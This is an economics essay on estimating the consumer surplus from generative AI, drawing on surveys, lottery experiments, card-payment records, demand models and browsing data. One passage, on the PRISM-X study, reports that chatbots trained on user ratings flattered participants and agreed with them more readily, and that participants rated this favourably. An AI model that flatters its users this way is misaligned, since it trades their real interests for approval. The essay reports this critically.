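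The user counts come from earlier dates than the valuations. For July 2025, the researchers used the 48% adoption rate from February 2025, but the rate had reached 55% by August. With the August rate, the 2025 total would be about $133 billion, and the growth to March 2026 would be 29% instead of almost 50%. The March total has a shorter lag, since it uses the rate from November 2025.

The age ranges also don't match. The researchers multiply the average value by the number of users aged 18 to 64, but their sample has no upper age limit, and more than a third of it is 55 or older. Older respondents tended to value AI more, so including them raises the average applied to younger users. Leaving users over 64 out of the user count lowers the total. These errors partly cancel out, but it's hard to tell by how much.

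The same team's other surveys show a more worrying discrepancy. In slides for a May 2025 conference, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a median of $25 a month for access to ChatGPT alone, about the same as for eating bananas or going to museums. They had collected those answers in December 2024 and March 2025, also on the survey platform Prolific. A few months later, users apparently wanted only $3.40 to give up every AI tool, including ChatGPT. The team called the slide results "very preliminary", and respondents in that project answered questions about some fifteen items in two and a half minutes, which may have changed how they thought about each one. Still, the median for much the same thing was $0.52, $3.40 or $25 within eight months, so the exact wording and setting of the question must matter a great deal.

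### When the payment is real

Respondents to the AI survey risked nothing by giving a careless or exaggerated answer, so their answers may show hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would do in a survey and what they do when the choice has consequences. Researchers usually address this by carrying out some of the choices.

In the summers of 2016 and 2017, Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked a representative sample of American Facebook users, recruited through a market research firm, whether they would give up Facebook for a month in return for a stated amount, from $1 to $1,000. They told participants that they would pick 1 in every 200 at random and carry out that person's choice. If the person had agreed to leave, the researchers would monitor their online status on Facebook for 30 days and pay only if they had stayed away.

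Participants then do best by answering truthfully. Suppose someone would need at least $40 to go without Facebook for a month. If they refuse an offer of $50 to seem to value Facebook more, they gain nothing, because the offer won't go up, and they lose a deal that would have left them $10 better off. If they accept an offer of $30, they may end up $10 worse off. The chance of being picked is small, but their answer affects them only if they are picked, so they have a reason to answer accurately. Economists call such a design incentive-compatible.

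The median user wanted $48.49 to give up Facebook for a month in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017. The margins of error were wide, from about $32 to $72 in the first year and from $27 to $52 in the second, so the fall could be due to chance. The answers varied in sensible ways. People who spent more time on Facebook, had more friends there or posted more often wanted more money, while people who also used Instagram or YouTube wanted less, presumably because they had alternatives.

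Another version lets people name their own price. In a laboratory in the Netherlands, the team asked students for the smallest sum they would accept to lose the use of their smartphone cameras for a month. *Accounting for free goods in GDP* quotes the procedure, in which a lottery picked 1 in 50 students and drew a random price. If a student's figure was above that price, they kept the camera and got no money. Otherwise, the researchers covered both lenses with signed tape that would break if peeled off, and paid the student a month later if the seal was intact. In this kind of lottery, the payment is the random price and not the student's own figure, so asking for more than their true minimum only raises the risk of missing a payment they would have accepted.

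The AI paper describes no enforcement and lists hypothetical bias among its limitations, so the blog post is wrong to assume that the team "no doubt did something similar" for generative AI.

Hypothetical answers seem to have been too low for Facebook, though critics often assume such answers are too high. According to the May 2025 slides, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found higher valuations for Facebook when the stakes were real. The 2019 results fit this. The median Facebook user's valuation of $37.76 a month would come to about $453 a year, while the median for giving up all social media for a year was $322 in a hypothetical survey the same summer. The comparison is imperfect because the hypothetical survey covered internet users in general, many of whom may care little for social media.

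A much larger experiment with real stakes also found that many people would refuse substantial sums to give up Facebook. Working with Meta, Facebook's owner, the team offered about 40,000 users in 13 countries between $5 and $100, or the equivalent in local currency, and carried out 1 in 50 of the choices. Around 400 people left Facebook for the money. The team estimated that 19% of users valued a month of Facebook at less than $5 and 27% at more than $100, compared with about 29% of users who would refuse $100 on the curve implied by the AI survey. Refusals on that scale are therefore not obviously a result of asking hypothetical questions. But the experiment did not test refusals at $500, on which much of the AI total depends, and people may misjudge the value of a quickly changing tool more than that of a social network they have used for years.

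Brynjolfsson and colleagues mainly reply that any bias probably affects every wave of the survey, which would make changes over time more informative than the level. They add that an anonymous online survey gives people little reason to answer in a way that makes them look good. The first argument works best when the same kind of people answer each time. But the estimated number of users grew by about 17 million between the first two waves, and newcomers to AI may exaggerate more or less than people who have used it for years. That first argument also supports only the estimated growth rate, not the $172 billion estimate itself.

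If a study actually paid people to give up AI, compliance would be harder to enforce than it was with Facebook, which displayed whether a person was online. Participants could use a different chatbot on a borrowed phone, or accidentally read an AI-written answer at the top of a search page.

### Selling versus buying

Even honest answers depend on whether the researcher asks people to sell or to buy, since the amount people would accept to give something up (WTA) is usually higher than the amount they would pay to get it (WTP). For a user who values AI at $11, the more likely cause of that gap is loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than one would enjoy gaining it. Tight budgets can't explain much of the gap in this case, because almost anybody could pay $11.

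The blogger stevenc81, in *What AI is actually worth*, argues that this gap and several other problems make the $172 billion five to ten times too high. The post cites a 2002 review by Horowitz and McConnell, which found that WTA averaged about seven times WTP across many goods. Dividing $124.50 by seven gives less than $18 a month, or about $24 billion a year in total. After considering three further corrections, stevenc81 settles on about $25 billion, with a plausible range of $5 billion to $60 billion.

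The gap is real, but the ratio of seven is an average over very different goods and may not fit chatbots. WTP also isn't clearly the better measure, because the choice depends on the starting point, and neither measure is a corrected version of the other. Asking users what would compensate them makes sense for estimating how much worse off they would be if a regulator shut the tools down tomorrow. To estimate the gain since a time when nobody had a chatbot, one could just as well ask what people back then would have paid to get one.

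People aren't used to paying for free digital services, and some state a very low willingness to pay (WTP) in protest when a researcher suggests that they should. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that this can make the gap between WTP and willingness to accept very large.

In their 2019 study, two ways of valuing the loss of search engines gave results that differed by a factor of at least 17. In the hypothetical survey, the median user wanted $17,530 to give up all search engines for a year. The researchers also used best–worst scaling, in which they repeatedly showed people a short list of losses, such as a year without email or a year of earning $500 less, and asked which was the best and which the worst. Participants never had to sell anything, and the researchers consider the results closer to willingness to pay. A year without search engines ranked between earning $500 less and earning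 $1,000 less.

In the ranking, respondents rated earning $1 less over a year as worse than losing Wikipedia or Instagram, which suggests that they weren't weighing the sums very carefully. Still, the two methods agreed closely on which services matter most, with a correlation of 0.911. Stated preferences seem fairly good at showing that people value search more than music streaming, but much worse at measuring the dollar value of either.

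Two of stevenc81's other corrections are weaker. The post halves the estimate because people who lost AI could turn to Google Search, Wikipedia or a colleague, but the survey question left all of those available, so a careful respondent would already have taken them into account. Users have 2.6 AI products on average, which shows that chatbots can replace one another, but that doesn't help anyone who has to give up all of them. A few people may have taken giving up "any AI tool", the questionnaire's wording, to mean giving up just one, which would make their answers too low. As the researchers point out, respondents may also have overlooked AI features inside search engines and other software, which would lower the estimate too.

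The post also uses the median to discount the total, which confuses the typical user with the average one. It makes the same mistake when it objects that about 94% of ChatGPT's weekly users decline to pay $20 a month for something supposedly worth $124.50 to them. The median user's figure was only $11, and people who decline to subscribe can still use the free version.

The objection about work is harder to answer. Almost half of the respondents use AI in their jobs, and they gave higher valuations than the rest. An employee might refuse $200 because a month without AI would mean missed deadlines or an awkward talk with the boss. Those harms belong in a measure of how much employees would mind losing AI. But part of the valuation also reflects extra output that the employer sells. GDP already includes that output, so adding the $172 billion to GDP would count it twice. Subtracting all work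 use would be too large a correction, because it would also remove the easier days and longer breaks that workers get from AI, which no official figure records.

### Who answers and for how long

The respondents came from Prolific, where people take surveys for pay. Quotas made the sample resemble American adults in age, gender and ethnicity, but people who earn money by answering questions online may differ from others in the same groups. In their May 2025 slides, Brynjolfsson and colleagues listed professional respondents, people who lie about who they are, and people who use a chatbot to answer for them as problems with such platforms. For the AI survey, the researchers used Prolific's tools for detecting bots and AI-written answers, and screened out people who answered exceptionally fast.

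They also argue that having too many AI users on the platform does little harm, because they survey only users and take the number of users from elsewhere. This addresses the number of AI users, but those on Prolific could still be keener on AI than users in general. About 44% of the sample said they used AI regularly, and frequency of use was the strongest predictor of a high valuation. One in four also reported having a paid subscription, whereas Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, found from card payments that only about 2.9% of American consumers were paying for a major AI service in April 2026. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the survey counted subscriptions paid for by employers and excluded people who don't use AI, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the sample overrepresents enthusiasts, which would make the mean valuation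 too high.

The last multiplication, by 12, assumes that a year without AI is twelve times as bad as a month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think it could be worse, which would make their total too low. A student can put off some tasks for a month and catch up afterwards, but not for a year. But a year also gives people time to find other tools, relearn old habits or hire help, so the later months may hurt less than the first.

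Brynjolfsson and colleagues' only evidence on how valuations change with the length of time given up comes from Facebook. In the 2019 study, the median valuation for two weeks was 2.7 times that for one week, and for a month it was 4.5 times. They take this as a sign that valuations rise faster than time does. That is clearly true for the second week, but a month is about 4.3 weeks, so its valuation is only slightly more than proportional, and the valuation per week falls after the first two weeks. Extending either pattern from one month of Facebook to twelve months of AI would be guesswork, which a survey could cheaply avoid by asking about a full year.

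## Inferring value from what people pay and choose

Buyers lose money when they overestimate what a product is worth to them, so purchases avoid the hypothetical bias of surveys. Kirby Plessas, a chatbot enthusiast interviewed for Michigan Public's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026), pays $40 a month for ChatGPT and Gemini together and uses them for things like planning family parties and adjusting cocktail recipes. The two subscriptions are presumably worth at least $40 a month to Plessas, but the payment doesn't show whether they are worth $41 or $400. To estimate the full value, economists fit a model of demand to the choices people make at different prices and qualities.

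### From choices to dollars

Suppose 1,000 people can subscribe to chatbot A, subscribe to chatbot B, or do without a subscription. Both plans cost $20 a month. 200 people choose A, 100 choose B and 700 choose neither. Economists describe such choices with utility, a score for how much a person likes an option:

Utility = V + personal taste, where V = quality − γ × price

V is the option's general appeal. The price sensitivity, γ, is the utility a person loses for each extra dollar of price. Doing without has a V of 0, and each person picks the option that gives them the highest utility. The logit model adds a standard assumption about how personal tastes vary, which makes the number of people choosing an option proportional to exp(V). So exp(V) is 1 for doing without, 200/700 = 0.286 for A, and 100/700 = 0.143 for B.

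We can't calculate γ from these numbers until a price changes, because an excellent expensive plan and a mediocre cheap one can attract the same number of people. Suppose A cuts its price by $5, to $15, and 292 people now choose A, 88 choose B and 620 choose neither. For A, exp(V) is now 292/620 = 0.471, so the cut raised V by ln(0.471/0.286) = 0.5, and γ is 0.5/5 = 0.1 per dollar.

The average surplus per person is then:

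Expected surplus = (1/γ) × ln Σ exp(V)

The sum covers every option, including doing without. Its logarithm is the average utility people get from their favourite option, relative to a world where neither plan exists. Dividing by γ converts that utility into dollars. Before the price cut, this gives (1/0.1) × ln(1 + 0.286 + 0.143) = $3.57 a month per person, or about $12 per subscriber.

| Situation | Choose A | Choose B | Choose neither | Surplus per person |
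|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both plans cost $20 | 200 | 100 | 700 | $3.57 |
| A cuts its price to $15 | 292 | 88 | 620 | $4.79 |
| B shuts down, A costs $20 | 222 | – | 778 | $2.51 |
| A shuts down, B costs $20 | – | 125 | 875 | $1.34 |

The second row is easy to check. The price cut adds $1.22 per person, or $1,220 in total. A's 200 existing subscribers save $5 each, which accounts for $1,000 of that. The other $220 goes to the 92 newcomers, who gain about $2.40 each. That is plausible, since none of them thought A worth choosing at $20 and all of them did at $15.

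Real price changes usually coincide with other changes. If a company raises its price on the day it releases a better model and keeps all its subscribers, an analyst who ignores the improvement would conclude that subscribers don't mind paying more, and would underestimate γ. Because the formula divides by γ, halving the estimate of γ doubles the estimated surplus.

In the example, losing A costs $2.23 per person and losing B costs $1.06, but losing both costs $3.57, slightly more than the sum of the two. The gap is small because a person's tastes for A and B are unrelated in this simple model. It would be much larger if people saw the two as near-copies. What each chatbot is worth, and how much its owner can charge, therefore depend partly on how easily another can replace it.

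### What card payments show

Egan and colleagues studied this with American credit and debit card records from January 2021 to April 2026, covering 174 million consumers and 114 billion transactions. Nordqvist (2026) explains in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* that the main analysis uses only months in which a person made at least 20 transactions. This restriction makes the records more likely to include the person's main card and leaves 82 million consumers.

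In April 2026, 2.9% of consumers paid for a service from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI. OpenAI had by far the most customers, at 2.4% of consumers, compared with 0.5% for Anthropic. Nearly all subscribers had basic plans costing $30 a month or less.

Subscribers also leave quickly. Annual retention was between 20% and 45%, depending on the provider. The implications for users' surplus depend on where the customers went. People who moved to a better rival are probably better off, while people who went back to a free version apparently decided that the paid one wasn't, or was no longer, worth an extra $20 a month. Switching increased around major model releases, which suggests that at least some customers left for a better rival.

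Egan and colleagues then estimated a structural model, which represents the decisions of buyers and sellers so that researchers can estimate what would happen with different prices or fewer providers. It improves on the simple logit by separating two reasons for paying for both ChatGPT and Claude. The customer may value AI highly in general, or each service may make the other more useful. One month of data can't distinguish these reasons, so Egan and colleagues used records that follow the same people over time. They found that people differ a lot in how much they value AI in general but have only weak preferences for particular providers, and increasingly treat the services as substitutes.

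Egan and colleagues conclude that competition will limit what providers can charge and that users will capture "a large share of the surplus". This seems well supported as long as the leading models stay about equally good, a condition they state. A provider whose model was clearly better than all others could charge much more.

A large share could still be almost any dollar amount, though. In the simple logit model, when only a few percent of people subscribe, the surplus per subscriber is roughly 1/γ dollars, so about $10 a month if γ is 0.1 and $5 if it is 0.2. Egan and colleagues found that consumers are highly sensitive to price. This partly explains why providers can't charge much, but it may also mean many subscribers value a plan at only a little more than it costs.

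### Why the survey found so many more subscribers

In the March 2026 survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 25.5% of respondents reported a paid subscription, almost nine times the share in the card records a month later. The survey covered only AI users, who make up about 56% of adults. Roughly 14% of all adults would then have a paid subscription, still about five times the share in the card records.

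Other payment data are much closer to the card figure. The Bank of America Institute found that about 3% of the bank's customer households paid for AI services in 2026, typically $20 a month. Illingworth's *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It* (2026) reports that PNC, another American bank, put the share at about 2% of households. PYMNTS's *AI Power Users Spend Like Small Businesses* (2026) describes an investor's analysis of spending data that found 4.5% of consumers paying for ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude.

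These sources could agree and still be wrong, because payment records can all miss the same purchases. Bank of America's analysts, for example, recognise AI services by the merchant's name, but a subscription bought through a phone's app store may appear as a payment to Apple or Google. A British study by Datta, Lambert and Schneider added estimates of app-store purchases to bank and card data and still found only about one adult in twenty paying for AI, according to the University of Warwick's *UK consumer spending on AI now over £1 billion per year* (2026). If the United States is similar, app stores explain a small part of the gap.

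Employer-paid plans, which only the survey counted, could explain much more of it. If 5% of American adults pay for AI themselves, they make up about 9% of users, and employer plans would have to cover the other 17% or so of the survey's respondents. Almost half of the respondents use AI in their jobs, so about a third of those would need an employer-paid plan, which is a lot but not absurd. In July 2026, the research group Epoch AI asked 469 American workers whether their AI plan for work was free, personal or provided by their employer. Adding that question to the Stanford survey would show how many of the 25.5% pay with their own money.

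The remaining explanation is that the survey's sample has too many AI enthusiasts. As an invented example, suppose subscribers would want an average of $250 a month to give up AI, other users would want $81.50, and the sample's mix of the two gives the survey's mean of $124.50. If only 9% of users were really subscribers, the mean would fall to about $97 and the total from $172 billion to about $134 billion. That reduction is smaller than the one from changing the $500 cap.

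### What payments miss about free users

The tenant who drafted a letter with a free chatbot gained $50 but paid nothing, so card records show the same chatbot spending for the tenant as for someone who has never used one.

Free users who decline a $20 monthly subscription are turning down only an upgrade, so their choice doesn't show that they place a low value on AI. Someone who values the free version at $100 a month and the paid version at $105 would refuse to pay $20 for the extra $5 of value. Similarly, a subscriber's payment shows only that the paid version is worth at least $20 a month more to them than the free one. The total value they get from AI also includes what the free version would be worth to them.

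A demand model built on subscriptions mostly measures the value of premium features. Researchers can't extend it to the free version by assuming a lower price, because that version has always been free, so they have never seen how many people would leave if it cost $2.

In the survey's population of roughly 206 million adults under 65, 2.9% is about 6 million people. For them alone to account for a surplus of $172 billion a year, each would have to gain about $2,400 a month. If the survey's total is even roughly right, nearly all of it comes from people using free versions or versions their employers pay for.

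### Votes, bids and developers' purchases

People who use AI for free still make choices. On LMArena, a public website, visitors type in a prompt, read answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the answer they prefer. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) used these votes to estimate the utility of different answers, letting tastes vary with the prompt. For example, people tend to want complex language in answers about coding but not in practical advice. Caoui then combined the utilities of answers into a utility for each model, using the mix of questions that people ask ChatGPT, and compared the models available in July 2024 with those available a year later.

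Users' average surplus rose by 38% assuming they pick the best model for every question, and by 54% assuming they stick to one company's models. Improvements in what Caoui calls model intelligence, such as reasoning and benchmark performance, accounted for 61% of the average user's gain. For practical advice, 44% to 47% of the gain came from qualities such as tone and formatting, which capability tests would mostly not measure.

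Votes on a free website contain no prices, so they can't be used to estimate γ or express the gain in dollars. Caoui therefore used the $98 a month from Collis and Brynjolfsson's survey as the value in July 2024 and calculated a gain of $37 to $53 per user per month. These figures aren't an independent check on the survey because they are calculated from its result. The starting date also looks wrong, because the $98 apparently comes from July 2025. If so, the same percentages imply a value of about $64 to $71 a year earlier and a gain of only $27 to $34.

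The percentages have weaknesses too. A vote shows only a difference in quality between two answers, so calculating a percentage gain requires an assumption about how good either answer is compared with no chatbot at all. The voters are people who enjoy comparing AI models, and they usually vote before they could have acted on an answer. They also strongly disliked tentative answers, so a tenant might vote for a confident letter that cites a repealed statute over a hesitant one that gets the law right.

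Researchers can put prices on such comparisons by asking for bids. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which. One was standard Llama, an open model from Meta, and the team had trained two others further on people's ratings of earlier answers. For each version, participants stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription, from $0 to $10. The rules were the same as in the lottery for smartphone cameras, except that participants were buyers. Under these rules, the best strategy is to bid what the subscription is worth to you. But Kirk and colleagues describe the bids as hypothetical, so they are closer to survey answers than to purchases.

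Participants bid $0.43 a week (about $1.90 a month) more for the version trained on their own past ratings than for the standard one. Training on everyone's combined ratings was worth $0.33 a week, so personalization added only about $0.10, a difference that could be due to chance. These amounts reflect the value of improving a small chatbot, as judged after a few minutes of conversation, and are weak evidence of what people would pay to have a chatbot at all.

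People's ratings may also reward things that aren't good for them. The trained versions flattered participants more and agreed with them more readily, and participants rated this favourably. Kirk and colleagues worry about the long-term effects. Behaviour was no better a guide, since the version that people wrote to first, or wrote to most, was their stated favourite only 30% to 39% of the time. Analysts should therefore be wary of treating time spent with a chatbot as a sign of its value.

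The best price data come from software developers, who often pay for AI models by the token, a small chunk of text. Many buy through OpenRouter, a marketplace where several companies may host the same model at different prices. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) compared daily price changes between hosts of the same model. The model's quality is the same on every host, so this avoids much of the confusion between price and quality, though they admit not all of it. They found that a 1% price cut raised the tokens sold by slightly more than 1%, an elasticity just above one.

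This makes spending a poor guide to value. Suppose a firm spends $1,000 a month on tokens and the price falls by 90%. If its elasticity is exactly one, it buys ten times as many tokens and still spends $1,000, but its surplus rises by $1,000 × ln 10, or about $2,300 a month. If it buys no more than before, its surplus rises by the $900 a month it saves. The actual gain is probably between these two figures, because some of the response that Demirer and colleagues measured comes from buyers switching hosts, which wouldn't happen if all hosts cut their prices together.

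Whichever it is, the gain goes to the developer at first. Users of the developer's app benefit if it becomes cheaper or better, but token purchases don't show whether it does.

### How much the keenest users gain

Demirer and colleagues observed only small daily price changes, so applying their results to a tenfold price cut requires extrapolating far beyond their data. Valuing subscriptions requires a similar extrapolation, but to higher prices. The surplus of the keenest users depends on what they would do at $60 or $100, and there is little evidence of that because most American subscribers pay about $20.

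Suppose 100 people subscribe at $20, and a price test shows that 61 of them would stay at $25. Several demand curves fit both numbers perfectly:

| Assumed effect of a higher price | Subscribers left at $60 | Average surplus at $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Each extra dollar loses the same number of people | 0 | $6 |
| Each extra dollar loses the same percentage of those left | 2 | $10 |
| Each 1% price rise loses the same percentage of those left | 9 | $16 |

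The middle row is nearly what the logit model gives when few people subscribe. About a quarter of the surplus on the last curve comes from prices above $60, compared with 2% on the middle curve. The data give no reason to prefer either curve.

The survey's curve has a much longer tail than any of these. By its fitted formula, more than half of the users who would refuse $20 to give up AI for a month would also refuse $200. On the middle curve in the table, practically nobody who pays $20 would pay $200. Some of this difference is real, since the survey asked people to sell all their access to AI, while a subscriber buys an upgrade. Some of it arises because the survey's formula uses the logarithm of the dollar amount, while the standard logit uses the amount itself.

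Egan and colleagues let people differ in their general taste for AI, so their model allows for a few very keen users. But when nearly all subscribers pay $30 or less, estimates of how keen those users are still depend heavily on the model's assumptions. People with two subscriptions provide a little more evidence, since they show what some users will spend beyond the first $20, but PYMNTS reports that only 13% of paying users ever add a second AI product.

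PYMNTS also reports that the top 1% of consumer AI spenders averaged $903 a month in August 2026, mostly on tools for building products. Some people will therefore pay a great deal for AI, but they are buying far more of it than a basic plan includes, often for what looks like a small business, so we can't tell from their spending what they would pay for the $20 plan. An AI company could find out by offering that plan to randomly chosen new customers at $40 or $60.

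## Measuring the time AI saves and what people do with it

Most users pay nothing for a chatbot, but they spend time on it. In *Valuing Consumer Products by the Time Spent Using Them* (2006), the economists Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow estimated the internet's value from the time people spent on it. In 2004, internet access made up only about 0.2% of Americans' spending, but they spent around 10% of their leisure time online, so spending data seemed likely to miss most of the value.

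Goolsbee and Klenow treated the wage as the price of an hour online, because that is roughly what people give up by not working. Someone who earns $60 an hour therefore faces a higher price than someone who earns $15. If well-paid people spend far less of their free time online than low-paid people do, that suggests the internet is easy to replace and the surplus is small. If they spend only a little less, the surplus is large. For example, a person who values time at $20 an hour and spends 10 hours a month online gives up $200 worth of time. If a 1% rise in the price of time always cuts their hours by 3%, their surplus is $100 a month. If it cuts them by 1.5%, the surplus is $400. Goolsbee and Klenow estimated the surplus at around 2% of "full income", which includes the value of leisure time, or several thousand dollars per user.

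### Why faster tools look worthless

This method suits things people enjoy for their own sake, such as videos, but fails for tools that shorten chores. Judged by time spent, a chatbot that writes the tenant's letter in a few minutes is worth only those few minutes, and a model twice as fast would be worth even less.

ChatGPT took up 0.40% of browsing time on American home computers at the end of 2024, according to *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026). YouTube's share in 2021 was 13.6%, which is 34 times as large, but browsing time is a poor measure of how much each site is worth.

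For chores, researchers need to measure the time AI saves. To do this, they need to know how long the task would have taken without AI. Measuring time saved also misses the gain from tasks that people would otherwise have skipped.

### What happened on home computers

Blank and colleagues looked for saved time in the browsing records of more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. The households had let Comscore, a company that measures web audiences, track their computers in return for rewards such as free software. The researchers used a language model to label 160,000 websites as productive, leisure, mixed or advertising. "Productive" includes shopping, homework and job hunting, so Google and Amazon count as productive. Facebook counts as leisure and YouTube as mixed.

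Comparing households that use ChatGPT with households that don't would be misleading. Someone who loses a job may start using ChatGPT to write cover letters and also spend more time on job sites, but ChatGPT didn't cause the extra job search. Blank and colleagues therefore used an instrument, meaning something that makes adoption more likely but affects later browsing only through adoption. Their instrument is a household's "exposure", the share of its 2021 browsing time spent on sites, such as Wikipedia and the flashcard site Quizlet, where ChatGPT could help with at least four of the five main activities. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so it can't have influenced these habits.

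They then compared browsing in 2024 with browsing in 2022 for 42,886 households, controlling for income, age, metropolitan area and the broad types of site each household had visited. If one group of households had about 2.7 times the exposure of another (one unit on their logarithmic scale), the share that had ever used ChatGPT by the end of 2024 was 1.9 percentage points higher in the more exposed group, and its leisure browsing had grown by about 2.9% more. If ChatGPT caused the whole difference in browsing, those additional adopters, about two in every hundred households, must account for it. The effect per adopting household would then be 0.029/0.019, or about 1.5 in natural logarithms (150 log points), which means that leisure browsing rose to about 4.5 times its previous level.

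The standard errors in this table follow from the published t-statistics:

| Browsing time | Effect of adoption, in logs | Standard error | As a multiple | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leisure sites | 1.512 | 0.72 | 4.5 | 1.1 to 18.5 |
| Productive sites | 0.011 | 0.52 | 1.0 | 0.4 to 2.8 |
| Mixed sites | −0.285 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.2 to 2.6 |
| All sites | 1.243 | 0.52 | 3.5 | 1.3 to 9.5 |

Blank and colleagues conclude that adoption left productive browsing unchanged, but their data would also fit a fall of almost two-thirds or a near tripling. Their estimates for the shares of browsing time are more precise. The leisure share rose by 31 percentage points (standard error about 7.5), and the productive share fell by 21.5 points (standard error about 8). If the instrument is valid, this is good evidence of a shift towards leisure but only a very rough estimate of its size.

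The central estimates are also hard to reconcile. Leisure sites took up less than a fifth of browsing time in 2021. In a household with that mix, multiplying leisure browsing by 4.5 and changing nothing else would raise total browsing to about 1.7 times its original level at most, but the estimate for all sites is 3.5 times. Households differ and the margins of error are wide, so both estimates could be right, but I expect the true effect on leisure to be well below 4.5 times.

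 The estimate for total browsing is probably too high as well.

One reason may be that Blank and colleagues had data only from home computers, so they counted households that used ChatGPT only on a phone or at work as non-adopters. They cite a February 2024 Pew survey in which 23% of adults had used ChatGPT, about twice the share of households they observed using it around that time. If exposure raised adoption by 3.8 percentage points instead of 1.9, the same difference in leisure browsing would imply that adopting ChatGPT multiplied leisure browsing by 2.1, not 4.5.

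The estimate is also sensitive to small differences between the groups that are unrelated to ChatGPT. If one percentage point of the 2.9% had another cause, the multiple would fall to 2.7. Students are a concern because many of the most exposed sites are for schoolwork, and a household with a teenager studying online in 2021 might well have had different habits by 2024 even without ChatGPT. Blank and colleagues partly address this with their controls, and they found no significant difference in browsing trends in the year before ChatGPT's release.

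Researchers examined which sites households visited in the same half-hour as ChatGPT to find out what people used it for. About 80% of browsing time in those periods was productive, 25 percentage points more than for similar households that never used ChatGPT. If time on ChatGPT itself counts as productive, that may account for part of the gap. The most overrepresented sites in those periods were Google, the classroom platform Instructure and the design site Canva.

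This pattern fits the idea that ChatGPT speeds up chores and leaves more time for fun. But gaming was one of the categories that grew, and a student who hands in an essay written by ChatGPT and then plays games would leave the same browsing record, even though they may have learned less.

It is also unclear where the extra time for leisure browsing came from. If productive browsing didn't fall, the time must have come from something that Comscore doesn't record, such as phone use, housework, sleep or seeing friends. Whether the household is better off depends partly on which of these it was.

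### From browsing time to efficiency

Blank and colleagues observed how long people spent on a tax website, but not whether they filed their taxes, so they used a model to estimate efficiency from time. In the model, households divide their time online between leisure and productive tasks, and each extra hour of either is worth less than the one before. The value of productive tasks drops quickly because a household needs to file each tax return only once. When a tool makes these tasks faster, households do somewhat more of them, but spend less time on them and more on leisure.

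The researchers used rainfall, which keeps people indoors, to estimate how households normally use extra time online. When rain raised total browsing by 10%, productive browsing rose by about 9.3% and leisure browsing by 13.7%. The standard errors are about 0.3 and 0.9 percentage points.

By that pattern, a rise of 151 log points in leisure browsing should come with a rise of 102 in productive browsing. The estimated rise was only 1. The model attributes the missing 101 log points to greater efficiency:

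(1 − η) × ln(1 + δ) = (0.931 / 1.374) × 1.512 − 0.011 = 1.01

Here δ is the efficiency gain, and η reflects how slowly productive tasks lose value as people do more of them. Blank and colleagues calculate a gain of 176% from exp(1.01), which is about 2.76. Their lower figure of 76% assumes ChatGPT also makes leisure more efficient, by half as much.

The result depends on five assumptions:

1. Browsing habits in 2021 affected the later change in browsing only through ChatGPT adoption.
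2. ChatGPT changed how efficient people were, but not their tastes.
3. People divide extra time online in the same way whether rain or ChatGPT is the cause.
4. The efficiency gain for leisure is between zero and half of the gain for productive tasks.
5. The average of η across all online activities is 0.9. The browsing data can't reveal this number, so the researchers chose the midpoint of a range they considered plausible.

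Even if all five hold, 76% to 176% is not the efficiency gain in the ordinary sense. Blank and colleagues call it a "scaled" gain, because it comes from the whole left side of the equation, including the factor 1 − η. With their preferred average of 0.9, that factor is only 0.16. Solving for δ then gives ln(1 + δ) = 1.01/0.16 = 6.25, which means that ChatGPT made productive tasks about 520 times as efficient. The last column of this table repeats the calculation for other assumptions in the paper:

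| Average η | Leisure gain relative to productive gain | Scaled gain reported | Efficiency multiple implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | None | 176% | 24 |
| 0.90 | None | 176% | 520 |
| 0.90 | Half | 76% | 32 |
| 1.00 | A quarter | 34% | 67 |
| 1.07 | Equal | 1% | 23 |

Blank and colleagues compare their figures of 76% to 176% with gains of roughly 25% to 56% in workplace experiments, but the figures in the last column are the ones comparable to those gains. In their example of fixing a leaking tap, one answer from ChatGPT might replace 20 to 30 minutes of forums and videos. A 12-fold gain is believable for that task, but not an average gain of more than 20-fold across all online shopping, banking and homework. Either the leisure estimate is therefore much too high or the model doesn't describe these households well.

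The range of 76% to 176% also leaves out sampling error, because it comes only from varying the assumptions. If the errors in the leisure and productive estimates were independent, the 1.01 in the equation would have a standard error of about 0.7, and its 95% confidence interval would include zero. The errors probably move together, which would narrow the interval.

Finally, the instrument identifies the effect on households that took up ChatGPT because it matched their browsing habits. These households probably had more to gain than households that tried it once out of curiosity. So the study is useful evidence that chatbots change how people spend their time at home, but we can't use it to estimate the value of that change by multiplying hours by a wage.

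### Time saved at work

Researchers can ask workers about both time and output. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, the Bank of Korea economists Donghyun Suh and Samil Oh surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. They asked workers how generative AI had changed the weekly hours they spent on each of their main tasks, and how their current output compared with their output before AI, which was set at 100.

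Working time fell by 3.8%, or about 1.5 hours in a 40-hour week, among people who had used AI in the previous week. It fell by 1.4% when non-users were included. About half of users saved almost nothing, while a small group saved more than 20%. A single task typically accounted for around 70% of a user's savings.

Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the gains primarily as leisure on the job, but "primarily" seems too strong. Leisure's share of time at work rose by 1.3 percentage points among AI users. In a 40-hour week that is about half an hour, a third of the 1.5 hours saved. Some workers may have gone home earlier, or the two measures may not match exactly.

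Workers who saved more time also reported a bigger improvement in job satisfaction, even when their output was the same. The link is weak, though, since a 3.8% time saving went with an improvement of about 0.15 points on a scale from −5 to 5, and happier workers may just give more positive answers to both questions.

Incentives seem to affect what people do with the time AI saves them. According to Kim in *Bank of Korea report*, a later analysis of the same survey did find output gains among the self-employed, professionals and heavy users. A self-employed translator who finishes early can take another job and keep the fee, whereas a salaried clerk may just be given more work.

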